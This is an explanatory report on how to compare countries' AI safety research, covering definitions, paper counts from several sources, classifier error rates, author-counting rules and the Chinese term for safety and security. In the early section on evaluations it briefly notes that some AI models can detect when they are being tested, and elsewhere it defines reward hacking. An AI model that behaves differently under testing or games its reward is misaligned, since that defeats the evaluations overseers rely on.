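# Measuring which countries lead in AI safety research, evaluation capacity and alignment talent

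## What national leadership in AI safety means and how it is measured

AI safety research aims to understand and prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Governments, research funders and journalists compare countries' contributions to it, most often by counting research papers, but the published counts disagree about who leads. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a post from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, puts the United States well ahead. Of about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, 30% had authors at American organisations and 12% had authors at Chinese ones. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), compiled by Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts China slightly ahead, with 28.8% of papers to the United States' 28.1%. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute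 for Human-Centered AI, counts 812 Chinese papers and 394 American ones at six AI conferences in 2025.

These groups counted different kinds of paper, in different places and years. The sections below explain the difference.

### Terms

AI safety research is work whose purpose is to understand or prevent serious harm from AI systems. ETO's staff had to set their own boundary for the field to count the research, and they acknowledge that no authoritative definition exists and that readers should treat their totals as estimates. The field covers ordinary engineering failures, such as an image classifier that breaks on unfamiliar pictures, as well as the possibility that highly capable systems escape human control. Responsible AI is a wider category that adds fairness, privacy and transparency to safety and security. Stanford's two-to-one figure is for responsible AI, and only 641 of the 1,521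 responsible AI papers that Stanford HAI found for 2025 concerned safety or security.

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A chatbot that agrees with a distressed user's harmful beliefs, when its developers wanted it to help, is a small, everyday alignment failure.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AILuminate evaluation covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. Testers first give a model ordinary prompts and grade its answers, then repeat this with prompts designed to break its safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower on the second set. Evaluation is also getting harder, because some models can now detect when they are being tested. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI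 Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists evaluations that work despite this problem among the most urgent needs.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, the United States has renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association.

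### What a country can lead in

"Leadership" covers at least six different things, and a country that comes first in one may be well down the list in another.

| A country may lead in | Usual indicator | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of safety research | Papers, patents | A trivial paper counts as much as an important one |
| Quality or influence of that research | Citations | Citations track attention and take years to build up |
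| Ability to test AI models | Staff, budget, computing power, access to models, legal powers | Resources on paper may exceed the tests that staff actually run |
| People | Researchers employed, students trained | Many people do safety work part-time or under another job title |
| Money | Grants, government budgets | Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety |
| Safety of the AI built there | Test results, grades for developers | A handful of companies decide the result |

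Quality is the hardest of these to measure. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) treats citations as a proxy for influence and explicitly not for quality, which is a sensible rule for safety research too.

The last row is where people most easily confuse a country with its companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.67 overall, OpenAI 2.31, Google DeepMind 2.08, xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai scored 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98. The American companies average 1.87 and the Chinese companies 1.04. But Meta is below Z.ai and xAI is barely above it, so nearly all of the American lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI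 and Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is in California. Zeng's group lists it as British, which lowers the American average to 1.81 and puts the United Kingdom first at 2.08 on the basis of that one company, although no company's safety has changed. Such a lead may also be of limited use to a government, because the researchers work for the company and the state can draw on them only as far as the law or the company allows.

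### Inputs, outputs and effects

Money, staff, computing power and legal powers are inputs, while papers, patents and completed evaluations are outputs. The aim is to produce effects such as fewer serious accidents, models that are harder to misuse, and developers fixing dangerous flaws before release. Most country comparisons measure only inputs and outputs because they are far easier to count.

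More safety research does not reliably make AI safer. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Safety papers also seldom measure real-world effects. *Whose Safety?* (2026) breaks down safety papers by type of evidence and shows that most rely on standard benchmarks or studies of model internals, while evidence from people, deployed systems and audits is rare. A country could double its output of such papers with no visible change in the safety of the AI systems its citizens use.

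Ranking countries by their number of AI incidents would partly measure how much AI each country uses and how much English-language media coverage it gets. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI cautions that the database's coverage leans toward English-language media and highly visible cases.

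Country size affects all of these measures. The data firm Zeki identified 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, the next country on its list. Per 100,000 inhabitants, Switzerland (110.5) and Singapore (109.5) lead, and the United States has 64.8. Zeki's figures cover all AI work and leave out China, so they can't show which countries lead in AI safety. A country's safety share is the proportion of its AI papers that are about safety. Singapore has the highest share in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, at 9.1%, but it has 745 safety papers to America's 9,319. Totals are better evidence of which countries shape the field, while the safety share is better evidence of a country's priorities, though it can also rise because the country's other AI research has shrunk.

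### When an indicator fails

An indicator is a countable quantity used to estimate something that can't be counted directly, as when papers are used to estimate research effort. It can rank countries correctly if it captures about the same share of the target in each one. If every country published half of its safety work, a ranking by papers would be accurate. But if companies in one country keep their findings in-house while universities in another publish everything, the ranking will be wrong even if the papers are counted carefully.

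ETO's data leave out non-public research and articles that appeared only in Chinese. These omissions bias comparisons between countries in different directions, and nobody knows how large either omission is.

Missing data also distorts country shares. In the 2026 AI Index's count of all AI publications, 39.3% of the papers for 2024 have no known country, usually because the author's institution is missing from the record. Excluding those papers from the total raises China's share from 17.8% to about 29%.

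An indicator can also measure something narrower or wider than its headline suggests. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who writes about bias in AI, the United States leads China by 389 papers to 60. Bias is one topic within responsible AI, the category in which Stanford HAI puts China far ahead for 2025. Second place in the bias study depends on the unit: China ranks second by number of authors (241 to Britain's 183), and Britain ranks second by number of papers (79 to China's 60).

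### Why general AI rankings cannot stand in for safety

Because safety data are limited, people are often tempted to use general AI rankings instead. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, has the most quoted figures.

The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. Epoch AI keeps adding to the underlying list, and the Stanford HAI web summary of the same chapter now gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Epoch AI selects models for technical advance, historical significance or high citation rates, not for safety. If anything, some of the models counted make safety harder to assess, since developers of several of the largest no longer disclose their training code or the size of their datasets, which leaves outsiders with less information for checking a company's safety claims.

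The order reverses for patents. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States 12.1%. The chapter's three example patents cover a method for allocating computing resources among services, a system for mapping natural hazards, and a headset display. All three are applications of AI and none is about making AI systems safe, so a country can accumulate patents like these without doing any safety research.

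Papers supply the clearest evidence, because ETO counts safety papers and all AI papers in the same database by the same rules. From 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 459,932 English-language AI articles with authors from Chinese organisations and 261,681 with authors from American ones. The order reverses for safety articles, with 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese, so ranking countries by total AI papers would misidentify the leader in safety. Safety made up about 4.5% of American AI papers and 1.5% of Chinese ones.

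Investment figures also don't show how much money went to safety. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, notes that private investment probably understates Chinese spending, because the Chinese state also invests through its own funds.

### Who compares countries, and for what

The right measure depends on the decision it informs, and users of these comparisons face different decisions. Stanford offers its Index to policymakers, researchers, journalists and business leaders, and maintains *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) so that users can compare countries on general AI indicators.

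A research funder mostly needs to know which problems lack people and money, and a country's rank is nearly useless for that. The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors hope it will inform research funding, contains no ranking. They think even rivals often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks. On that view, a good safety paper from China also benefits the United States, and the sensible comparison is between the work done worldwide and the work needed.

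A ministry deciding whether to build its own testing body should compare staff, access to models and legal powers, and can ignore paper counts almost entirely. Diplomats need a counterpart with influence at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged China's new association promising because it elevates experts who seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and because a speech by Xi Jinping suggested that they might have influence with the leadership. The same analysts were unsure about the future of the American institute. Bibliometric tables do not contain this kind of information.

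Journalists tend to make country rankings from whatever data is available. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) drew on accepted papers at a single general AI conference, where the United States had about 32% and, by some readers' count, mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half. Zeng's group wrote that its index does not seek to sort countries into paragons and laggards, but it also published an overall score for each of 40 countries. Economy Middle East then printed a top ten and reported that Saudi Arabia ranked eleventh in the world.

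Once the purpose is clear, the work has a natural order, which the sections below follow. The first step is to decide which papers count as safety research, because every later number depends on that choice. The next is to count the papers by country and credit the institutions and companies behind them. The sections after that cover patent and funding data, the capacity to evaluate AI models, and the number of people in the field, each of which needs its own methods, and then the few measures that researchers have built specifically for safety work. The last step, which is optional, is to combine the results into one ranking. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives guidance on how to do this.

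## Deciding which papers count as safety research

Few papers are labeled as safety research, and the databases contain millions of records. Counting safety papers by country therefore requires a definition of the field and a way to apply it at scale. Analysts have used keyword lists, classifiers trained on examples, and language models that classify each paper from its title and abstract.

All of these methods make mistakes, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of papers labelled "safety" that really are safety papers, and recall is the share of real safety papers that get the label. If a collection holds 100 safety papers and a method labels 120 papers, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. A looser method usually finds more of the real safety papers but also mislabels more of the others, so recall rises as precision falls.

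### Keyword lists

Stanford HAI uses keywords to select papers for the AI Index. Its staff collect the papers from six conferences: the general AI conferences AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, and two smaller ones on AI's social effects, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They then search the papers for terms in four categories: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, and security.

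The security list has 15 terms. Some are very general, such as "safety" and "attacks", and another, "fraud detection", would match a paper on detecting stolen credit cards. None of the four lists contains "alignment", "deception" or "reward hacking" (an AI system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted). A paper on reward hacking is counted only if its abstract also uses a listed term.

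The staff then read the papers that matched ambiguous words such as "bias", and a language model judges the rest from their titles and abstracts. This removes false matches, but it can't recover papers that matched no keyword.

Two of the conferences, FAccT and AIES, offer a rough test of how many papers the keywords miss. FAccT exists for research on responsible AI, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) classes only 67% of FAccT's 2025 papers as responsible AI, and 55% of those at AIES. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used much longer keyword lists and kept 91% of FAccT papers and 92% of AIES papers from 2020 to 2025. The comparison is loose because the years differ, but it suggests that the AI Index method finds between 60% and 75% of what a longer list would find.

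To study how much AI safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as discrimination, Roytburg and Miller took 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields. They tested the terms on 225 papers, split equally between safety, ethics and neither. The safety terms matched 90.67% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the papers they should have excluded. They include "testing" and "validation", which appear in many machine learning abstracts.

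The safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, which probably inflates the recall. And 41.3% can't be the error rate on the full collection of 102,329 conference papers. At that rate the safety terms alone would have matched roughly 40,000 papers, but all 216 terms together matched 11,831. An error rate measured on a small, hand-assembled test set can be badly wrong for the collection an analyst wants to count.

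The accuracy of the keyword matches also varied by venue. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to check them and kept 602 of 613 from ICLR, but only 2,156 of 6,174 from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing. A bare keyword count will therefore overstate the safety research of a country whose researchers publish mostly on language processing, compared with one whose researchers publish mostly at ICLR.

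### Trained classifiers

*New features*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), calls keyword search brittle because an analyst can overlook an important word and researchers change their vocabulary over time. Experts who read the papers would do better, but they can't read millions. ETO instead trains a classifier, a program that learns from examples which articles belong to a subject.

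To build its safety classifier, ETO staff wrote a definition of AI safety and assembled a small development set of articles. They then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety, mostly from keywords but also from cues such as publication year, and took further rules from a commercial labelling platform. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time on the development set and used them to label a much larger training set. These "weak" labels are quick to produce but partly wrong. ETO trained the classifier on them, tested it on a separate validation set, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO's *Documentation* puts the full database at over 280 million scholarly articles across all subjects.

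Training on weak labels lets the classifier learn wording that no rule mentions, because it uses the full abstract, but it can also learn the rules' mistakes. Publication year is therefore a risky cue. A rule that treats recent papers as more likely to be about safety would add some artificial growth to the trend that ETO reports.

ETO uses a deliberately broad definition that covers AI safety, security and related concerns. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO staff found prominent clusters of work on data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (identifying inputs unlike anything in the training data). ETO warns that the classifier sometimes labels unrelated articles as safety research.

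Classifiers do better on subjects with clearer boundaries. A classifier trained on the subject tags that authors choose for their own preprints identified AI papers with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. Safety is a smaller and vaguer category than AI as a whole, so a safety classifier would probably do worse.

### Language models that read abstracts

A public tracker that appeared in 2026 covers all 55,794 main-conference papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash reads each title and abstract and puts the paper in one of four classes:

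- AI safety, which here means risks from the most advanced models and from misaligned ones
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Each safety paper then gets one of 17 subdomain labels and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it. 2,328 papers (4.2%) were classified as safety research.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
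|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The subdomains are very uneven.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
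| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Four subdomains account for 73% of the papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, has nine papers in eight years. This is partly because the tracker leaves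 out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where its makers acknowledge much safety work appears. A country whose researchers specialise in control would therefore barely appear in the tracker's counts.

Unlike a keyword list, a language model can follow a written definition. Roytburg and Miller told theirs to ignore keywords and judge a paper's core focus. The examples they gave it counted a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content as safety, but not protecting a system from ordinary cyberattacks. They then checked 120 of the model's decisions themselves. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, so the model disagreed with each of them about as often as they disagreed with each other. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check gives little evidence about papers the whole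 procedure missed.

The tracker's write-up doesn't report precision or recall, but its makers publish the prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check a sample. They considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but gave up after finding that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

### How the definition changes the trend

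Stanford HAI's AI Index and the tracker cover largely the same conferences but show different trends. In the AI Index, responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at the general conferences in 2025, a share that has been flat since 2019. In the tracker, the share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The AI Index and the tracker nearly agree about the present but are far apart on 2019. An 8% share of the 2,701 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that year would be about 216 responsible AI papers, but the tracker found nine safety papers. Most of the gap must come from what each one counts. The AI Index total includes fairness, privacy and explainability, while the tracker puts fairness and explainability in classes separate from safety. The tracker's safety class also centres on risks from the most advanced models, so it contains few papers from before such models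 existed.

The counts still differ when the comparison is limited to the AI Index's "security and safety" category. Stanford HAI counts 276 such papers at six conferences in 2023 and 641 in 2025. The tracker covers three conferences and counts 101 papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025. Much of the difference comes from the tracker's two largest subdomains, interpretability and alignment, because the AI Index files interpretability under transparency and has no keyword for alignment.

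Both sources show that safety work has grown faster than the conferences since 2023. Accepted papers at the tracker's three conferences rose 1.9-fold by 2025, security and safety papers in the AI Index rose 2.3-fold, and safety papers in the tracker rose more than sevenfold. It is hard to tell how much of the sevenfold rise is new research. A method based only on titles and abstracts will also count familiar work that authors describe in safety terms because the topic has become popular.

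The definition of safety research affects how much weight each year gets in a country comparison. About 91% of the tracker's safety papers date from 2024 or later, so a country ranking over its full eight years would mostly reflect the last three. Under the AI Index definition, a country's strong fairness or privacy research from 2020 counts.

### How a small error rate can reverse a ranking

Classifier errors don't cancel out when countries publish different numbers of AI papers. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of safety papers and wrongly labels 1% of other papers as safety. Country A publishes 30,000 AI papers, 3% of them on safety, and Country B publishes 60,000, 1% of them on safety. The classifier would count 1,101 safety papers for A and 1,134 for B, although A actually published 900 and B published 600.

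| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Real safety papers | 900 | 600 |
| Safety papers that the classifier finds (90%) | 810 | 540 |
| Other papers that it labels by mistake (1%) | 291 | 594 |
| Measured count | 1,101 | 1,134 |
| Precision | 74% | 48% |

A classifier with the same error rates in two countries can still rank them in the wrong order. For example, if country A publishes 50% more safety papers than country B, but B publishes twice as many papers on other topics, the classifier will mislabel about twice as many of B's papers as safety research. In this example, B's measured count exceeds A's once the false positive rate passes about 0.9%.

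The measured count is M = rT + f(N − T), where T is the true count, N is the country's total number of AI papers, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Solving for T gives T = (M − fN) / (r − f). For country B, T is (1,134 − 600) / 0.89 = 600.

False positives that occur at the same rate in every country add more articles to the safety count of the country with more AI papers and a lower safety share. In ETO's data that country is China, which has more AI articles than the United States and whose authors are less prevalent in safety research than in AI research as a whole. Uniform errors therefore can't explain the US lead in that dataset, but error rates that differ between the two countries could.

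### Correcting the counts by hand

To correct the counts, an analyst draws 200 papers at random from those the classifier labelled as safety in each country, hides the authors' affiliations, and has someone judge each paper against the written definition. In the example, about 147 of A's 200 papers and 95 of B's would be real safety papers. Multiplying those proportions by the measured counts gives about 809 for A and 539 for B, which is enough to put the two countries in the right order.

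Each country needs its own sample. Precision across both countries together is about 60%, and multiplying both counts by 60% would leave B ahead.

The corrected figures still leave out the safety papers that the classifier missed. Finding them by reading rejected papers is slow, because only 90 of A's 28,899 rejected papers are about safety, or one in 321, and only one in 981 of B's. A quicker way is to collect known safety papers from each country, using a specialist workshop or a database built by experts, and measure the classifier's recall, which is the proportion of them it labels as safety. Concordia AI, which follows AI safety work in China, keeps a hand-built database that could serve for Chinese papers. Such lists tend to favour well-known papers, which are probably easier to recognise, so the measured recall is likely to be a little high. If recall is 90% in both countries, dividing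 the corrected figures by 0.9 gives estimates of about 900 and 600.

With a sample of 200 papers per country, the margin of error is about 75 papers for A and 87 for B, which is small enough that the lead holds. With 50 papers per country, the margins roughly double and the two ranges overlap, so the analyst should call the ranking unsettled. Reading 200 abstracts takes perhaps a day, which is much less work than building the dataset.

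### Where researchers disagree about the boundary

Hand-checking assumes that the person reading knows what a safety paper is. Several large topics lie on the boundary.

Including or excluding fairness research changes the totals most. ETO's definition and the AI Index include it, while the tracker treats it as a separate subject, as do Roytburg and Miller. After filtering, Roytburg and Miller had 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, 2,959 that matched only ethics terms, and 609 that matched both. Adding the ethics-only papers nearly doubles the safety count at these conferences.

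Privacy research is harder to classify because the same technique can serve different purposes. Machine unlearning, which makes a trained model lose particular information, can remove someone's personal data or knowledge that would help a user build a weapon. The AI Index lists it as a privacy term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, list it once among methods found only in safety research and again among the privacy methods that both fields study.

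Whether robustness research counts as safety research depends on how serious the harm has to be. Work on image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar pictures counts under ETO's broad definition. If safety means preventing serious harm, that work might count when the classifier steers a car but not when it sorts holiday photographs, and abstracts often omit the intended use. Adversarial robustness and interpretability together make up 41% of safety papers in the tracker, so a reader who doubts that most of this work bears on serious harm could exclude both categories, reducing the total from 2,328 to 1,373.

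Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the divide between safety and ethics, which they treat as two parts of responsible AI. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset of their own and from the output of 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. Selecting papers by who wrote them is a fourth method, and it avoids arguments over which terms count as safety. But the choice of labs determines much of the country mix in advance, so the method suits a comparison of safety and ethics better than it would suit a country ranking.

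A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By those scores, 95.4% of the papers stayed within their own field. Only 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. On a checked subset, agreement between the researchers and the model was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. The scoring disagreements can't have changed the main result much, because such a large majority of papers stayed within their own field.

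Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found many shared topics, including interpretability, flawed benchmarks, misuse and weak governance. The two fields overlap more in their authors than in their papers. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched both safety and ethics terms across their work. A broad definition therefore adds a mostly separate ethics literature to the count, though many of the same researchers contribute to both.

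### The translation problem

Chinese papers raise a further difficulty because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator could choose either for a title that contains it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, keeps both, as in his ChinAI newsletter issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The issue covers a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

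The Chinese report shows how broadly "safety" can be defined. It covers jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), "value alignment lapses", criminal tools built on open-source models, and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact). It also covers the spread of poor AI-generated content, citing a news platform that blocked more than 930,000 such items. Most English-speaking safety researchers would recognise the first two topics as part of their field but might leave the last to media scholars.

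The same institute's safety benchmark has changed scope but kept its name. ChinAI notes that the first version, in April 2024, tested models for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination. An analyst who counted each release as evidence of Chinese safety testing would be grouping together results on quite different risks.

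Translation affects each selection method differently. The AI Index puts "safety", "security" and "cybersecurity" in a single category, so it includes a Chinese paper whether the translator chooses "safety" or "security", but it also includes ordinary cybersecurity work. A prompt that excludes traditional cybersecurity, such as Roytburg and Miller's, may wrongly exclude a Chinese alignment paper whose English abstract says "security" throughout. ETO avoids some of this confusion because it omits Chinese-only articles.

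Content security papers are hard to classify because, in Chinese usage, the term means keeping forbidden or harmful material out of what a platform or model publishes, and the forbidden material can include political speech. A method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb may also stop it from discussing a banned political topic. A language model prompted to accept any method for reducing "harmful content" would probably label papers on either use as safety research. Excluding all of this work would also be wrong, since some of it is the same engineering that American labs call safeguards. Someone who reads Chinese has to check what each paper's method is meant to block, which is another reason to hand-check Chinese papers separately.

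### Broad or narrow

The first argument for a broad definition is that researchers haven't agreed on one, which is why ETO defines the field broadly. A broad definition also holds up better over time. Few people in 2019 could have listed the topics now in the tracker, but researchers were already working on adversarial attacks and on explaining models, and some of that work contributed to today's safety research. A broad definition is also fairer to countries where researchers organise the subject differently, as the *anquan* example shows.

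Someone who wants to know which country does most to prevent serious harm from AI learns little from a broad count that includes papers on gender bias in word lists and fraud detection. Such a count can also hide big changes in individual categories. The AI Index's flat 8% includes a security and safety category that more than doubled in two years.

A narrow definition stays closer to the question and exposes neglected work, such as the nine papers on control, which makes it far more useful to a funder. But it relies on the vocabulary of a fairly small group of researchers, many of them at American and British organisations, so it may favour those countries because of the terms their researchers use. It also leaves so few papers that one can change the ranking, as when nine papers from 2019 are divided among countries.

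The narrow definition seems the better main measure for comparing countries where the numbers are large enough, with the broad one as a check. Analysts can apply both with little extra work if they sort papers into separate classes from the start, as the tracker does. If they also publish the label for each paper, readers who think fairness belongs in safety can add it back. The choice of definition hardly matters if the same country leads under both. If different countries lead, they probably specialise in different problems, which analysts can identify from the counts for each class.

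## Counting safety papers by country

Databases assign papers to countries by the authors' affiliations (the universities, companies and institutes listed under their names), not their nationality. A Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate at Berkeley therefore adds to the American count. Compilers sometimes blur this distinction. ETO's Research Almanac, a set of online tables of publication statistics, counts authors by the country of their organisation, but its notes refer to some articles lacking information about "author nationality".

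A paper count measures where safety research happens. A government that worries about keeping its researchers needs to count them by where they trained and where they are moving.

### Papers with no country

Software usually finds the author's affiliation on the paper or in the publisher's record, matches it to a list of known institutions, and looks up where the institution is. If any step fails, the paper stays in the world total but adds to no country's count. This happens often with preprints, because many authors upload them without entering an affiliation in the metadata. An author with positions in two countries can add to both countries' counts.

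Many articles in ETO's data have no recorded country. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The counts for the ten leading countries add up to 31,796, and that total includes internationally co-authored articles more than once. So at least 40% of the articles have no recorded author from any of the ten. Some of those come from smaller producers, and the rest have no recorded country.

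Missing affiliations change a ranking only if they are more common in one country than in another. ETO has 11,829 American articles and 6,772 Chinese ones for those six years. If a fifth of American safety articles had no recorded country, the true American figure would be about 14,800, and 54% of Chinese articles would have to lack a country for China to match it. That seems unlikely, so the United States probably did lead over the whole period. The order of Germany (2,588), the United Kingdom (2,471) and India (2,327) is much less certain, because they are within 261 articles of each other and small differences in the quality of their records could put them in any order.

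The same arithmetic can test whether language explains the gap. ETO collects articles with English titles and abstracts, so it includes a Chinese-language paper only if the journal also prints an English abstract. To close the gap, China would need about 5,000 safety articles in six years that appeared only in Chinese, or 75% more than it has in the English-language data. Nobody has counted such articles. Work done for Chinese regulators is probably the most likely to be missing, so an analyst interested in it shouldn't rely on an English-language count.

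### Whole and fractional counting

Many safety papers have authors in more than one country. Whole counting gives each of those countries one full credit per paper, and fractional counting splits one credit among them.

Suppose country X has four papers, all by authors based there, and country Y has six, each with half its authors in third countries.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4, all domestic | 6, each half foreign |
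| Whole count | 4 | 6 |
| Fractional count | 4 | 3 |

Country Y leads under whole counting and country X leads under fractional counting. Both rankings are correct, because whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting is closer to measuring how much of the work its researchers did.

Analysts can split credit for an international paper by country or by author. If a paper has nine authors in China and one in the United States, splitting by country gives each country half the credit, while splitting by author gives China 0.9 and the United States 0.1. Splitting by author seems fairer here, but it assumes that all ten authors did equal work, which is rarely true.

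Whole counting gives a country full credit for a paper with even one author there, so it favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, which tend to be small. A paper by a German and a French author counts once for Germany and once for France, so adding up the totals of European countries overstates Europe's. ETO avoids this by counting an article once for Europe if any author works there.

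Stanford HAI doesn't state its counting rule, but it must be using whole counting. Its counts for the ten leading countries in 2025 add up to 1,811, although there were only 1,521 papers, and fractional credits could never add up to more than the number of papers. Stanford HAI also lists Hong Kong separately, with 98 papers. A paper with authors in Shenzhen and Hong Kong counts once for China and once for Hong Kong, so the combined figure for the two is between 812 and 910.

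The counting rule matters more when the gap between countries is small. Even if America got full credit for its 394 papers, it would pass China in a fractional count only if Chinese authors made up, on average, less than half the authorship of China's 812, so China would almost certainly stay ahead. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, China has 9,521 papers and the United States 9,319, a 2% lead that is effectively a tie. If Chinese authors made up 80% of the authorship of China's papers and American authors 82% of America's, a fractional count would give 7,617 to China and 7,642 to the United States.

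### Three counts

The table puts the three best-known counts side by side. They differ in almost everything an analyst can choose.

| | ETO | *Global Index for AI Safety* | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2018–2023 | Published February 2025 | 2025 |
| Papers drawn from | English-language articles in all subjects | DBLP, a bibliography of computer science | Six AI conferences |
| What counts | AI safety, defined broadly | AI safety | Responsible AI |
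| Total | About 45,000 | About 33,000 (implied) | 1,521 |
| United States | 30% | 9,319 papers (28.1%) | 394 papers (26%) |
| China | 12% | 9,521 papers (28.8%) | 812 papers (53%) |

The American share is similar in all three, between 26% and 30%. Nearly all the variation is in China's share, which ranges from 12% to 53%.

Several things could explain why China's share in the *Global Index for AI Safety* is more than twice its share in ETO's data. DBLP covers computer science, so it leaves out most safety work in law, medicine and the social sciences, and American researchers may do more of that work. The index also takes a wide view of safety. Its introduction covers risks from malicious use and privacy breaches to existential risk, and a group working in Chinese, where one word means both safety and security, may include more security papers. China's output has also grown so fast that any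 count weighted towards recent papers will favour it. An analyst could separate these explanations by applying one definition to both databases. Until someone does, the two sources together show only that China's share is somewhere between an eighth and three-tenths.

ETO has published its count for three overlapping periods, which allows a comparison between editions.

| Years | Safety articles | US | China | Europe | US, most cited tenth | China, most cited tenth | Europe, most cited tenth |
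|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | – | 30% | 16% | – |

The American share appears to have halved in two years while China's stayed the same, but part of that fall can't be real. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but ETO gives only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The two periods differ only in that the later one replaces 2018 with 2024, so American organisations would have to have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the same table shows their output rising by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO must have changed its records between editions, either by reclassifying articles or by losing track of some affiliations. Its percentages can be compared within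 an edition but not across editions.

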